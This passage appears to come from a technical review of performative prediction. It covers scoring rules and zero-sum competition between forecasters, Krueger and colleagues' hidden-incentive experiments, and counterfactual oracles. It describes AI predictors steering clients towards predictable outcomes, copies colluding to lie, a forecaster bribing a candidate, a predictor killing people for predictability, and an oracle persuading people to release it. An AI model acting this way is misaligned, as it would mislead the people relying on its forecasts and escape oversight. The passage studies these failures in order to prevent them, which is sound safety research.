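If a client goes back to an ordinary scoring rule to avoid giving the forecaster a stake, the rule can fail even more badly than the running example suggests. Suppose a hospital performs an operation only if the forecast gives it at least a 95 percent chance of success, and otherwise prescribes a drug that works half the time. The operation actually succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the forecaster honestly reports 90 percent for the operation, the hospital prescribes the drug and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25. If it reports 95 percent, the hospital operates and the expected score improves to −0.0925.

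Here the forecaster does best by making a false forecast for the action the hospital takes, whereas in the running example that forecast was accurate. Boeken and colleagues prove that the Brier score, the logarithmic score and many others fail in this way for some method of turning forecasts into decisions. This can happen even when the target is forecast-invariant and every action always has some chance of being taken. Paying for results would not get this hospital honest forecasts either, because the exaggeration leads to better treatment and so to a higher payment.

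The problem is the variance term in the expected Brier penalty, which a forecaster can reduce by influencing the outcome. The client would like to penalize only the squared error, (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true probability once the forecast is public, but it doesn't know q. No penalty based on a single yes-or-no outcome can match the squared error on average for every q, because the penalty's expected value is linear in q for a given forecast, while the squared error is quadratic.

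Two outcomes are enough. Suppose the client takes the same action twice after the same forecast, and the results y₁ and y₂ are independent, each with probability q of being 1. The client charges the forecaster

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Because the results are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Each factor has an expected value of p − q, so the expected charge is (p − q)², which no longer includes the variance term. The table shows this for a true probability of 0.8.

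| Results | Probability | Charge for reporting 0.8 | Charge for reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| One success, one failure | 0.32 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| Two failures | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Average charge | | 0 | 0.09 |

A negative charge is a payment to the forecaster. The honest forecaster breaks even on average, while the false report costs 0.3², or 0.09.

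Boeken and colleagues give a formula for any number n of results from the same action, at least two. If m is the share of successes, the charge is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

With two results, m is (y₁ + y₂)/2. Each result is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and the formula simplifies to p² − p(y₁ + y₂) + y₁y₂, which is the product above. If the client takes several actions, it calculates the charge for each and averages the charges, weighted by how often it took each action. This requires at least two results for every action it took. The client does not need to know how likely it was to take each action, as it would if payments were divided by that probability. Boeken and colleagues also give a version for quantities such as temperature or income.

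### When every correct forecast costs nothing

Boeken and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper score, the expected error charge is zero if the forecast is correct for every action the client might take, and positive otherwise. The target need not be forecast-invariant, as long as some correct forecast exists. In the hospital example, the expected charge is zero for the honest forecast and 0.05², or 0.0025, for the exaggerated one. In the bank example, announcing that a run was certain had the best expected Brier score, but its expected error charge is 0.0029, while the charge for the correct forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent is zero.

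The forecaster now has no reason either to prefer the panic or to avoid it. In the running example, the lie that switches the client to action 2 includes an accurate forecast for action 2, so its expected charge is zero, the same as for honesty. Even a very small outside interest in action 2 would make the lie worthwhile. The charge does not penalize a self-fulfilling prognosis either. The hospital that withheld radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, and then correctly predicted that only 20 percent would survive, would pay no more on average than one that treated them and correctly predicted 40 percent.

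A client that always takes the action with the best forecast can break the tie by adding a small payment for success. If the forecast affects the result only through the decision, honesty both minimizes the error charge and maximizes the chance of success. Honest advice and an honest forecast for the recommended action are then strictly best for the forecaster. The payment gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome again, but in theory any amount is enough, even one cent, so the client doesn't need to know the gap between the actions. The client must still decide what counts as success.

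### When there is a second outcome

A hospital that gives the same forecast and treatment to many similar patients has plenty of repeated outcomes, as does a company that shows one advertisement to thousands of customers. But a country holds a particular election only once, and a board that replaces its chief executive cannot rerun the year to see a second result.

The number of outcomes does not affect whether honesty is best on average, but individual charges vary widely when the number is small. If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecaster reports 0.6, the average charge is 0.01, but the charge for any one pair of outcomes is 0.16, −0.24 or 0.36. A client would need many pairs to distinguish this forecaster from an honest one, and an AI system would need many to learn the difference in training.

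Independence is harder to secure than repetition. Patients can infect each other, and depositors at two branches of the same bank may react to the same rumour. If two results have a correlation of ρ, the expected charge becomes

(p − q)² + ρq(1 − q).

With ρ = 1, the client is in effect counting one result twice, and the charge is the ordinary Brier penalty. A small correlation leaves a small incentive to influence the outcome. In the earlier example, the fixed point was 0.30 and a one-point change in the forecast moved the true probability by 0.2 points. The best report under the Brier score was 0.233. With two results and a correlation of 0.1, the best report is about 0.294.

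## Scoring two forecasters against each other

A client that will see only one result can still remove the variance term if two forecasters predict that result. Suppose forecasters A and B report p and r for an action that truly succeeds with probability q, and the client pays each of them its own Brier score minus the other's. A's expected payment is

[−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)] − [−(r − q)² − q(1 − q)] = (r − q)² − (p − q)².

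The variance, q(1 − q), lowers both scores equally, so it cancels out. A can gain only by being closer to the truth than B. If B is equally accurate whichever action the client takes, A therefore gains nothing by steering the client towards a more predictable action.

Hudson turned this into a general mechanism. With n forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others:

Sᵢ = sᵢ − (sum of the other forecasters' scores)/(n − 1).

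Here s can be any symmetric, strictly proper score, such as the Brier or logarithmic score. The payments always add up to zero, so this is called *zero-sum scoring*. If the forecasts disagree, the client judges each action by the most favourable forecast for it, then takes the action whose forecast is best. Othman and Sandholm had proved that no symmetric score can guarantee the best action when a client that follows the max rule has only one forecaster. Hudson proves that two forecasters are enough, provided that both know the true probabilities.

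### Why one honest forecaster is enough

In the running example, a lone forecaster scored with the logarithmic rule gained 0.131 by reporting 0.2 for action 1 instead of the true 0.5. The table shows the case of two forecasters who both honestly report 0.25 for action 2.

| A's report for action 1 | B's report for action 1 | Action taken | A's expected payment | B's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
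| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only A lies, the client still sees B's forecast of 0.5 and takes action 1, so A's lie is scored and A loses 0.223. If both lie, the client takes action 2 and they tie, but either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth instead. The two lies are therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no forecaster can raise its score by changing only its own report.

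The larger a forecaster's lie, the more a rival can gain by reporting honestly. Hudson describes an intensive care unit treating patients who have a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. A lone forecaster would claim that extra care makes things worse, because deaths are easier to predict without it. Under the logarithmic score, it would gain about 0.18 by claiming a 95 percent chance of death with extra care. If two forecasters made this claim under zero-sum scoring, either could gain about 1.9 by reporting 20 percent instead, and the patients would get the extra care.

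### The proof

Hudson first shows that every forecaster expects a payment of zero in any equilibrium. With two forecasters, either can guarantee zero by copying the other's whole report, since both then get the same score whatever the client does. Each therefore expects at least zero in equilibrium, and because the payments add up to zero, neither can expect more.

The rest of the proof rules out two kinds of lie. It works for any number of forecasters and actions, but the running example with two forecasters shows the main idea.

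1. Suppose A reports more than 0.5 for some action, and this is the highest forecast, so the client takes that action. The forecast must be an exaggeration, because no action succeeds more than half the time. B can report the truth about this action without changing the decision, because the client looks only at the highest forecast. B then has a better score than A and expects more than zero, which cannot happen in equilibrium.
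2. Suppose nobody reports more than 0.5 for any action, but A reports less than 0.5 for action 1. B can report exactly 0.5 for it. No other forecast is higher, so the client takes action 1, and B again expects more than zero.

In equilibrium, both forecasters must therefore report 0.5 for action 1, and the client must take it. (If another action ties at 0.5, Hudson assumes that the client has a fixed way to break ties.)

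The same argument works for any consistent ranking of forecasts, including rankings that can't be expressed as an average. For example, a hospital could reject every treatment with more than a 1 percent risk of death and rank the others by how many patients they cure, without having to put a number on the value of a life.

### What remains unknown about actions not taken

Hudson calls this combination of payment and decision rules *quasi-strictly proper*. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the client takes the best action. Only an honest forecast for the action taken maximizes a forecaster's payment. Honesty about the other actions never lowers that payment, but it may not raise it.

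There is a limit to how wrong the forecasts for those other actions can be. Suppose both forecasters are honest about action 1 but report 0.01 for action 2. A could then report just over 0.5 for action 2, which makes the client take it. A gains because that forecast, though also wrong, is much closer to the truth than B's. Calculating when A no longer gains this way shows that, under the logarithmic score, reports between about 0.08 and 0.5 for action 2 are possible in equilibrium. Under the Brier score, any report from 0 to 0.5 is possible. Hudson notes that the logarithmic score rules out a forecast of zero for something that might happen, because the penalty would be infinite, while the Brier score may not.

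A different decision rule makes honesty strictly best for every action. The client takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action with the best forecast. If both report 0.01 for action 2, either can correct the figure to 0.25, which makes the client take action 2 and earns the honest forecaster about 0.6. In equilibrium, both forecasters report the truth about every action and the client takes the best one. But the rule is fragile, because even a rounding error can change the client's decision. If the forecasters agree on action 1 and one of them reports 0.26 instead of 0.25 for action 2, the client takes action 2.

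### Other ways to combine the forecasts

A client may find it hard to ignore the less favourable forecast when two forecasters disagree. Hudson offers several alternatives.

**Averaging.** The client averages the forecasts for each action and takes the action with the best average. Hudson proves that this works with two forecasters if the client's preferences meet a standard condition that expected-utility maximizers satisfy. If both forecasters report 0.2 for action 1 and one switches to 0.5, the average rises to 0.35, and the client takes action 1 instead of action 2.

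Larger groups can keep making a false forecast because no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone. Suppose ten forecasters all report 0.1 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. If one of them raises action 1 to 1 and cuts action 2 to 0, the averages become 0.19 and 0.225, so the client still takes action 2. A group of forecasters acting together could change the decision and profit from it, so the guarantee holds again if they can form coalitions. Hudson sees little reason to use more than two forecasters, since two are enough for all the other results.

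The client can pick one forecaster at random and take the action that forecaster rates best. Suppose A and B both lie about action 1. If A becomes honest, the client believes A and takes action 1 half the time, so A expects to gain half of 0.223. In equilibrium, the forecasters agree on which action is best, so the random choice doesn't affect what the client does.

**Randomizing among acceptable actions.** A client that also wants honest forecasts for the runner-up actions can sometimes take a runner-up. With zero-sum scoring, it can exclude terrible actions and randomize only among those it would accept if it knew the truth. Chen and colleagues' method does not allow it to exclude terrible actions.

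Suppose the client takes the best-looking action 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks from the other actions whose forecast is at least 0.2. A third action that succeeds 1 percent of the time would never be taken. The forecasters cannot keep the client from taking action 2 by both reporting 0.1 for it, because either could report 0.25, make it eligible again and expect a small gain in score.

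The client doesn't have to divide scores by the probability of the action either. Two honest forecasters each expect a score of zero from every action, so neither gains if the probabilities change. The client doesn't need to know those probabilities exactly. Hudson considers this useful for training an AI system that proposes actions and gets feedback on their predicted results. If the predictions steered the choice, the system would learn to propose actions that are easy to predict instead of ones that people want.

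### Searching through many actions

A detailed list of actions can be very long, like the 200 restaurant dishes the professor had to choose from. Hudson shows that the professor can find the best dish with far fewer comparisons by repeatedly halving the list. She asks what would happen if she chose from each half, keeps the half with the better forecast, and repeats this until one dish is left, which takes eight rounds for 200 dishes.

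The forecasters must predict what she will choose within each half. In the last round she compares two dishes, so by the main theorem she will choose the better one. In the round before, forecasting a pair of dishes therefore means forecasting the better of the two, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the full list. The proof requires that forecasters receive no payment beyond the zero-sum score.

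The professor can also shorten the search by asking a separate forecaster which dish she will choose, and then comparing that dish with all the rest as a group. If the forecast is right, one comparison is enough. But the forecasters still have to know how good the best of the other 199 dishes is.

### Whether another score could do the same

Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. If a symmetric score can be quasi-strictly proper for any consistent preferences the client might have, it must be zero-sum in the form above, apart from an added amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, such as a fixed fee. Hudson's forum post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* explains that the theorem covers only scores that strictly reward honesty about whichever action the client takes, because a designer could always alter a zero-sum score in situations that never arise in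 equilibrium. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, and that developers would have to build them in.

The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric payments. For instance, a client could give one forecaster a share of the result for recommending an action and pay the other an ordinary proper score for predicting what that action will achieve. The client then gets good advice and an honest forecast even if the forecasters know different things. But this brings back the drawbacks of paying for results, whereas zero-sum scoring only requires the client to say which forecast it prefers.

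Comparing forecasts may be harder than judging a single outcome that has already happened, because a forecast may spread probability over thousands of possible outcomes. Hudson acknowledges that people already struggle to evaluate forecasts over ten or more outcomes, and suggests that two AI systems could debate how to group the outcomes until splitting the groups further would no longer change the client's mind.

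### Experiments with a simulated client

Hudson tested the mechanism in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network simulated the world. It took an action and eight numbers describing the situation, and returned the probability of each outcome. A simulated client with random preferences received the predictions and chose an action at random, with a higher chance of choosing actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred.

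The predictors were neural networks trained with the logarithmic score. Ordinary training adjusts a network to make its predictions more accurate for the data it is given. Hudson's training also took into account how each prediction changed the client's choice, so a network could improve its score by steering that choice. Hudson deliberately allowed this to make the experiment a demanding test of whether competition could prevent steering.

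The first experiment compared this training with two kinds of zero-sum training. In the *exact* version, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same network and scored them against each other.

| Training | Accuracy for the actions taken | Accuracy across all actions | Client's utility |
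|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Rose the most | Rose at first, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Zero-sum, either version | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

The differences between zero-sum training and no intervention were statistically significant. Without competition, the steering also reinforced itself. When the network's prediction for an action was poor, it could improve its score by steering the client away from that action, which left little incentive to correct the prediction.

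A short calculation shows why the exact version works. Let d be the probability that the client takes a given action, s the network's expected score for that action and t its rival's. The network's total payment is the sum of d(s − t) over all the actions. A small change in its predictions alters this total by

sum of d × (change in s) + sum of (change in d) × (s − t).

The first sum rewards accuracy and the second rewards steering. With an identical rival, s equals t for every action, so the second sum is zero. The algorithm then behaves like one that ignores the effect of predictions on the client, and Hudson reports that the two produce nearly identical adjustments in training. The success of the exact version therefore confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about forecasters that plan and compete.

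In the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer and tried to train this out of them. He compared the two zero-sum versions with ordinary training that ignored the effect on the client. The exact version performed about as well as ordinary training. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further, and gave the client higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over ordinary training but not over the exact version, so the extra benefit of competition is less certain.

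Hudson suggests that small differences between the two predictions help because a forecaster gains when the client takes an action it predicted more accurately than the other forecaster did. This rewards the network for bringing neglected actions back into use, where their forecasts can be corrected. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson suggested instead that the differences led the client to try a wider range of actions during training. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

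The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, gave only the better half of the actions a chance of being taken, used more than two predictors, or first trained the networks on historical data. These checks make it less likely that the findings depend on one design choice, but they all use the same kind of artificial world. Hudson names tests with real data as a next step, and no later study seems to have run them yet.

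### When one forecaster knows more

The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If their knowledge differs, the incentive to steer can return in full. Hudson's forum post gives the example of a forecaster that knows nothing and considers every outcome equally likely.

Suppose B reports 0.5 for both actions in the running example, A knows the true probabilities, and the client averages their forecasts. If A is honest, the averages are 0.5 for action 1 and 0.375 for action 2, so the client takes action 1 and both forecasters break even. If A reports 0.2 for action 1, its average falls to 0.35 and the client takes action 2. A then expects to gain 0.131, exactly what a lone forecaster gained from the same lie. B's score is the same whichever action the client takes, so subtracting it from A's score leaves A's incentives unchanged.

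Using only the most favourable forecasts creates a different problem, because one forecaster's honest mistake can determine the client's choice. Suppose B sincerely but wrongly believes that action 2 has a 60 percent chance of success. The client takes action 2 whatever A says about it. A expects to gain 0.253 from B's mistake, so it has no reason to change the client's choice. To change it, A would have to exaggerate action 1's chance of success above 60 percent, and would expect to lose about 0.02 by doing so. Hudson notes that small errors should still lead to a nearly optimal choice under reasonable preferences, but large errors can mislead a client that always believes the most optimistic forecaster.

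Two equally skilled forecasters may hold different information. Each then has a reason to report how an action will turn out *if the client takes it*, which can differ from how it would turn out in general because the client takes an action only when the reports favour it. The decision is therefore evidence about what the other forecaster knows. The same kind of confounding distorts prices in decision markets.

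Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information. In *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, the Manifund page that tracks the research grant, Hudson writes that such a rule is unlikely to exist without unrealistic assumptions. The forum post offers a more hopeful conjecture that forecasters who repeatedly publish and revise their predictions might come to share what they know. A proof would have to rule out forecasters misleading the others in early rounds and benefiting from the others' mistakes later.

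A commenter on the post considered applying the mechanism to logical inductors, theoretical algorithms that form probabilities from the bets of many simulated traders. These traders already compete for a limited pool of wealth, so their gains and losses add up to zero. But the commenter argued that a wealthy trader who knows something the others don't can still profit by steering the decision towards a more predictable action. The commenter proposed giving each trader a twin with the same knowledge and scoring the two against each other. This would remove one motive for manipulation but would not guarantee reliable probabilities for rejected actions.

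### Whether copies of one model would compete

Two copies of the same AI model are a natural choice for the two forecasters, and training both takes little more compute than training one. The copies also have the same information, so Hudson considers the problem of private information less urgent for AI systems than for people. The dropout experiment partly supports this view, since steering did not return when the predictions differed slightly. But random noise in a network is a much smaller difference than one forecaster having information that the other lacks.

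If the two forecasters are copies of the same model, each can predict what the other will do. A model that follows causal decision theory treats its copy's report as fixed and expects to gain by being more accurate, so it competes. A model that follows evidential decision theory expects its copy to report whatever it reports itself. Their scores would then always be equal, and every report, honest or not, would earn zero. The score gives such a model no reason to prefer honesty to lying, so a slight preference for action 2 could determine what it reports.

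Training against a frozen copy builds in the causal view, because the algorithm treats the rival's prediction as a constant. A capable model might still reason differently once deployed. Ensuring that models adopt causal decision theory and keep it is an open problem, according to Hudson's forum post. The alternative is to use separate models of similar ability and hope that guessing where one has the advantage is too hard to be worth the effort. Hudson expects this to work only as a stopgap, and not for sufficiently powerful models.

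### Agreements to lie

Forecasters that care only about their scores cannot all benefit from colluding, because the scores add up to zero, but this changes if they also care which action the client takes. Suppose two forecasters both want the client to take action 2 and value that result at v each. If both report 0.2 for action 1, the client takes action 2 and each gets v. A forecaster that deviates from this report gains 0.223 in score, but the client then takes action 1 and the forecaster loses v. If v is more than 0.223, neither has a reason to deviate, so they don't need an explicit agreement.

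A smaller lie is easier to sustain because the reward for turning honest is smaller. If both forecasters report just below 0.25 for action 1, that reward falls to about 0.144. The client could multiply all the payments, and with them the reward for honesty, but it would need to know how much the forecasters care about the decision. The commenter who proposed twin traders also warned that zero-sum scoring does not change a trader's other preferences about the world, and that a designer would have to prevent the twins from learning to cooperate.

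Training should discourage collusion to some extent. A network that colludes with its rival on a false report scores lower than it would with an honest one, so the training algorithm tends to push it away from the false report. This protection depends on the algorithm finding the better report, and it ends when training does.

### Influence outside the listed actions

Another commenter wondered whether competing forecasters might try to make the world less predictable. Hudson replied that this would hurt all of them equally, so the effect would cancel out. The commenter then described a forecaster that bribes the favourite in an election to withdraw and predicts that the other candidate will win. Hudson agreed that forecasters able to act in other ways could gain like this, but pointed out that a predictive model can only predict by default. The bribe gives the forecaster an advantage because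 no other forecaster knows about it. Zero-sum scoring therefore still rewards a forecaster for making events predictable only to itself, although it removes the reward for making them predictable to everyone.

A forecast can also affect an outcome directly, as the newspaper's forecast of a bank run did. Hudson's forum post includes a version for such cases. One forecaster's prediction is published, and the other forecaster then makes a private prediction after seeing it. If the published forecast is p and the true probability becomes f(p), the private forecaster does best by reporting f(p). Under the Brier score, the published forecaster's expected payment is then

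−(p − f(p))².

This is the error charge of Boeken and colleagues with the sign reversed, but the client needs only one outcome to calculate it because the private forecaster supplies the comparison. It shares the weakness that the forecaster has no reason to choose the forecast that keeps the bank open, although it also has no reason to cause a panic at the bank to improve its score.

### Using competition in real training

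Developers train language models mostly on existing text, which the models' predictions cannot change. Hudson doubts that such training alone can teach a model how to behave when its predictions do have effects. Zero-sum scoring needs decisions that respond to predictions, and having people make enough of them would probably be too expensive. Hudson suggests having simple AI decision makers respond to the predictions instead, and mixing these exercises into the rest of the training. A model might learn to avoid steering only in the exercises and still steer people who rely on its predictions, though Hudson thinks that would be an unnatural thing for it to learn.

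## Training predictors without feedback from their own effects

Payment rules and competition between forecasters are meant to make it unprofitable for a forecaster to influence outcomes through its predictions, even when it could. A developer can also try to train predictors so that none scores better or survives selection because of how its predictions affected the world. Whether this works depends on where the training outcomes come from and how the training algorithm uses them.

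### What ordinary training responds to

When a report of p gives the event probability f(p), the slope of the expected Brier loss is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

Only the second term rewards influence. Ordinary gradient training follows only the first term, because it treats the recorded outcome as a constant when it adjusts the model to reduce the difference between prediction and outcome. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 0.30 and a slope of 0.2, the first term is zero at 0.30, so ordinary training stops there. The second term is 0.08 there, so an algorithm that followed both terms would keep lowering the report until it reached 0.233.

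An algorithm that learns by trial and error also learns from its forecasts' effects on outcomes if the forecasts are published before the outcomes occur. It tries different forecasts and repeats those that scored well, including those that did so because they changed the outcome. Training on past questions, as AI forecasting startups reportedly do, avoids this.

Some forecasting systems involve little additional training. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that prompts existing language models to search for evidence and update a written summary of it before giving a probability. Murphy tested the system on 400 past questions from late 2025, dated after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. To stop it from looking up the answers, he filtered searches by date, removed leaking results and blocked the sites that published the outcomes. An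 audit still flagged later information in 1.5 percent of the remaining search results. Leaks of this kind reward a system for finding the published answer, which is different from rewarding it for influencing the outcome.

However, even past outcomes can be influenced by predictions. For questions taken from prediction markets, Murphy's system also receives the market price, which substantially improves its forecasts. If traders use AI forecasts, both the prices and the events may already reflect earlier systems' predictions.

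### Retraining on the results of earlier forecasts

A fixed point is the simplest case of a *performatively stable* predictor, one that best fits the outcomes of its own use. Hudson credits Juan Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the term "performative prediction" in 2020 and notes that much of the later work concerned stability.

Developers can reach a stable forecast without looking for one. Suppose a company publishes a forecast, records how often the event happens, publishes a new forecast fitted to those records, and repeats the process. With enough data and a strictly proper score, each new forecast equals the frequency that the previous one produced, so a forecast of p is followed by a forecast of f(p). In the example with a slope of 0.2, each round moves the forecast four fifths of the way to the fixed point. A forecast that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.34, then 0.308, then 0.302.

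The bank example has three fixed points, so the result depends on the starting forecast. Applying the bank formula repeatedly gives these figures:

| Round of retraining | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

Retraining moves forecasts that start below the fixed point at 60 percent towards 10 percent, and forecasts that start above it towards 90 percent. Near the fixed point, each round enlarges any deviation by about a fifth. Both final forecasts are accurate, and the training data don't show that one leaves the depositors much better off. A company whose first records came from an unusually bad year could end up with forecasts that sustain a panic permanently.

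Retraining may also never settle on a stable forecast. In the epidemic where policy makers impose distancing whenever the forecast exceeds one half, a forecast of 1 leads to distancing, which prevents a large outbreak. The retrained predictor then forecasts 0, so policy makers don't impose distancing and a large outbreak occurs. The forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

### How steering could still arise

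Ordinary gradient training may choose a bad fixed point by accident, but it does not reward a predictor for choosing one. Hudson describes four ways in which a predictor could nevertheless come to steer outcomes:

- The model might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to do so.
- Something other than the gradient might select among models, such as a training method that copies the most successful ones, or economic competition.
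- A model trained only on historical data might start to steer when its developers deploy it somewhere it knows it can influence the outcome.
- Developers might build powerful models by some process that does not rely on gradients.

The third route is hard to rule out by testing on past questions. When nobody can affect the outcome, a model that outputs its actual estimate gives the same answers as one that outputs whatever will score best, so training on such questions can't distinguish between them.

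*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides experimental evidence for the second route. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and tests which changes to training would reveal it. In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other number loses all its randomness at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes later predictions easier.

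Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made the false prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but large populations often learned to make the false prediction. A learner that happened to make it then had easier numbers to predict, so it scored better and the algorithm copied it.

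In the second test, each learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating cost half a point in the current round and added one point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, which should teach it to defect. Under population-based training, it often cooperated, even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its score already includes the benefit when the learners are compared.

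Even without selection between models, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It did so because it credited the current action with a reward that the previous action had earned. An algorithm therefore may not ignore the future even when it is set to do so.

### Moving learners between environments

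Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next step easier, a competing learner gets the benefit. In most settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, but small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

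Context swapping failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news service. Users became more interested in topics that the service recommended, and came back more often if they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, population-based training predicted users' clicks more accurately than ordinary training did, but it also changed the users faster. Above 60 percent accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the audience, and context swapping did not prevent this.

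Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into all three environments, so their results do not show how often real systems have it. They do show that a developer can reveal an incentive by changing how models are selected, without changing the loss function.

A forecasting company could make the same kind of selection without intending to. Suppose it uses one model in some towns and another elsewhere. The first always puts the risk of a bank run at 10 percent, and the second always announces that a run is certain. In the bank example, their expected Brier losses are 0.090 and 0.054, respectively. If the banks are independent, the gap between their average losses reaches twice its standard error after about 340 forecasts from each model. A company that keeps the model with the better record would probably keep the one that causes runs, although neither model plans.

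### Models that ignore their later predictions

Some proposals for using AI safely assume that a predictor won't try to influence what it predicts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider using language models to predict what people would write or discover in hypothetical circumstances. For example, a user might supply text about a researcher starting a project and ask for a report from a year later. They assume that the model is *myopic*, so it makes each output the best prediction possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. A predictor that isn't myopic might seize resources to improve its predictions. Hudson cites their work for the most extreme version of this worry, that a predictor might kill people because dead humans are much more predictable than live ones.

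A predictor with this kind of myopia could still cause a bank run, because a single forecast is enough to start one. To avoid this, the predictor must also ignore the effect of its current forecast.

Hubinger and colleagues believe that it may be easier to train a model to pursue accurate prediction than other goals, because prediction is a simple objective. But they warn that knowing a model was trained on prediction is not enough to use it safely, since it could do anything in unfamiliar situations. They also worry that a model might predict the output of other AI systems, perhaps without the user realising it. For example, a user who asks for a report might receive a prediction of what a hostile AI would write, and an accurate prediction could persuade or mislead the reader just as the original would.

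### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to reward accuracy while removing the answer's effect on its own score. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. A person asks the oracle a question, and the oracle records an answer.
2. A random draw determines whether the system hides the answer. The oracle cannot affect the draw.
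3. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
4. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read the answer afterwards.

Let E be the event that the answer is hidden, and let I be 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. If F is the quantity in question, o the answer and S a proper scoring rule, the reward is

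R = I × S(F, o).

The oracle can be rewarded only for answers that stay hidden, and a hidden answer cannot affect F. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this for a very capable AI that might use its answers to talk people into releasing it. Such persuasion would not increase the oracle's reward, which is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

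Suppose the newspaper hides 1 percent of its forecasts, and the risk of a bank run is 8 percent when it publishes nothing. When the forecast is hidden, an answer of 8 percent has an expected Brier loss of 0.0736, and an answer of 100 percent has an expected loss of 0.92. Multiplied by the 1 percent chance of hiding, these losses give expected rewards of −0.0007 and −0.0092. Forecasting a certain run was the best strategy when the newspaper scored every published forecast, but its expected penalty is now more than twelve times that of the honest answer. If the newspaper publishes the 8 percent forecast, the risk rises slightly, to about 9.3 percent.

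Learning this way is slow. At a hiding rate of 1 percent, the newspaper must ask about 10,000 questions to obtain 100 scored answers, and it has to do without those 100 answers. The automatic scorer must also be safe from manipulation.

### Questions a counterfactual oracle cannot answer

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may be far from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did read it, a company earned 70 percent of its original profit plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A correct prediction of 6 for the unread case led to an actual profit of 7.8 when people read it.

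The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. By the formula, published answers are always too low by 30 percent of the original profit, which gives an average squared error of about 19. The correct public forecast for the company that would have earned 6 is 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle is not trained to give it.

Other questions fail because nobody would learn the true answer on the occasions when the oracle's answer is hidden. An oracle can usefully say whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment on those occasions. The same problem arises for the client choosing between action 1, with a 50 percent chance of success, and action 2, with 25 percent. If the client always takes action 1 when it has no advice, the scorer never checks the forecast for action 2.

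The client could fix this by tossing a coin to choose between the actions whenever the forecasts are hidden. Both forecasts would then have a chance of being scored, and neither could affect the coin toss. The client would take action 2 in only one decision in 200, and its overall chance of success would fall from 50 percent to 49.875 percent. This method resembles Hanson's proposal to count only bets settled by a random decision. It also weakens the objection that a client will break its promise to randomize, because a client that hasn't seen the forecasts has less reason to override the coin.

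This arrangement can fail if the client asks a second oracle. When the first answer is hidden and the client asks another oracle the same question, the first must predict a world in which people probably read the second answer. If the client always keeps asking until it gets an answer, no oracle predicts a world without forecasts. Each could predict that a later oracle will announce a panic and so cause one, and the prediction would be correct.

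Koen Holtman later described a variant in which the system chooses its answer by planning in a model of a hypothetical world that its designers have deliberately made different from the real one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which may only choose from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. People read its answer before it is scored, so it can still raise its score with self-fulfilling predictions. The problem is worst for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, such as which share price will rise most after the answer is announced.

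### Consequence-invariant training

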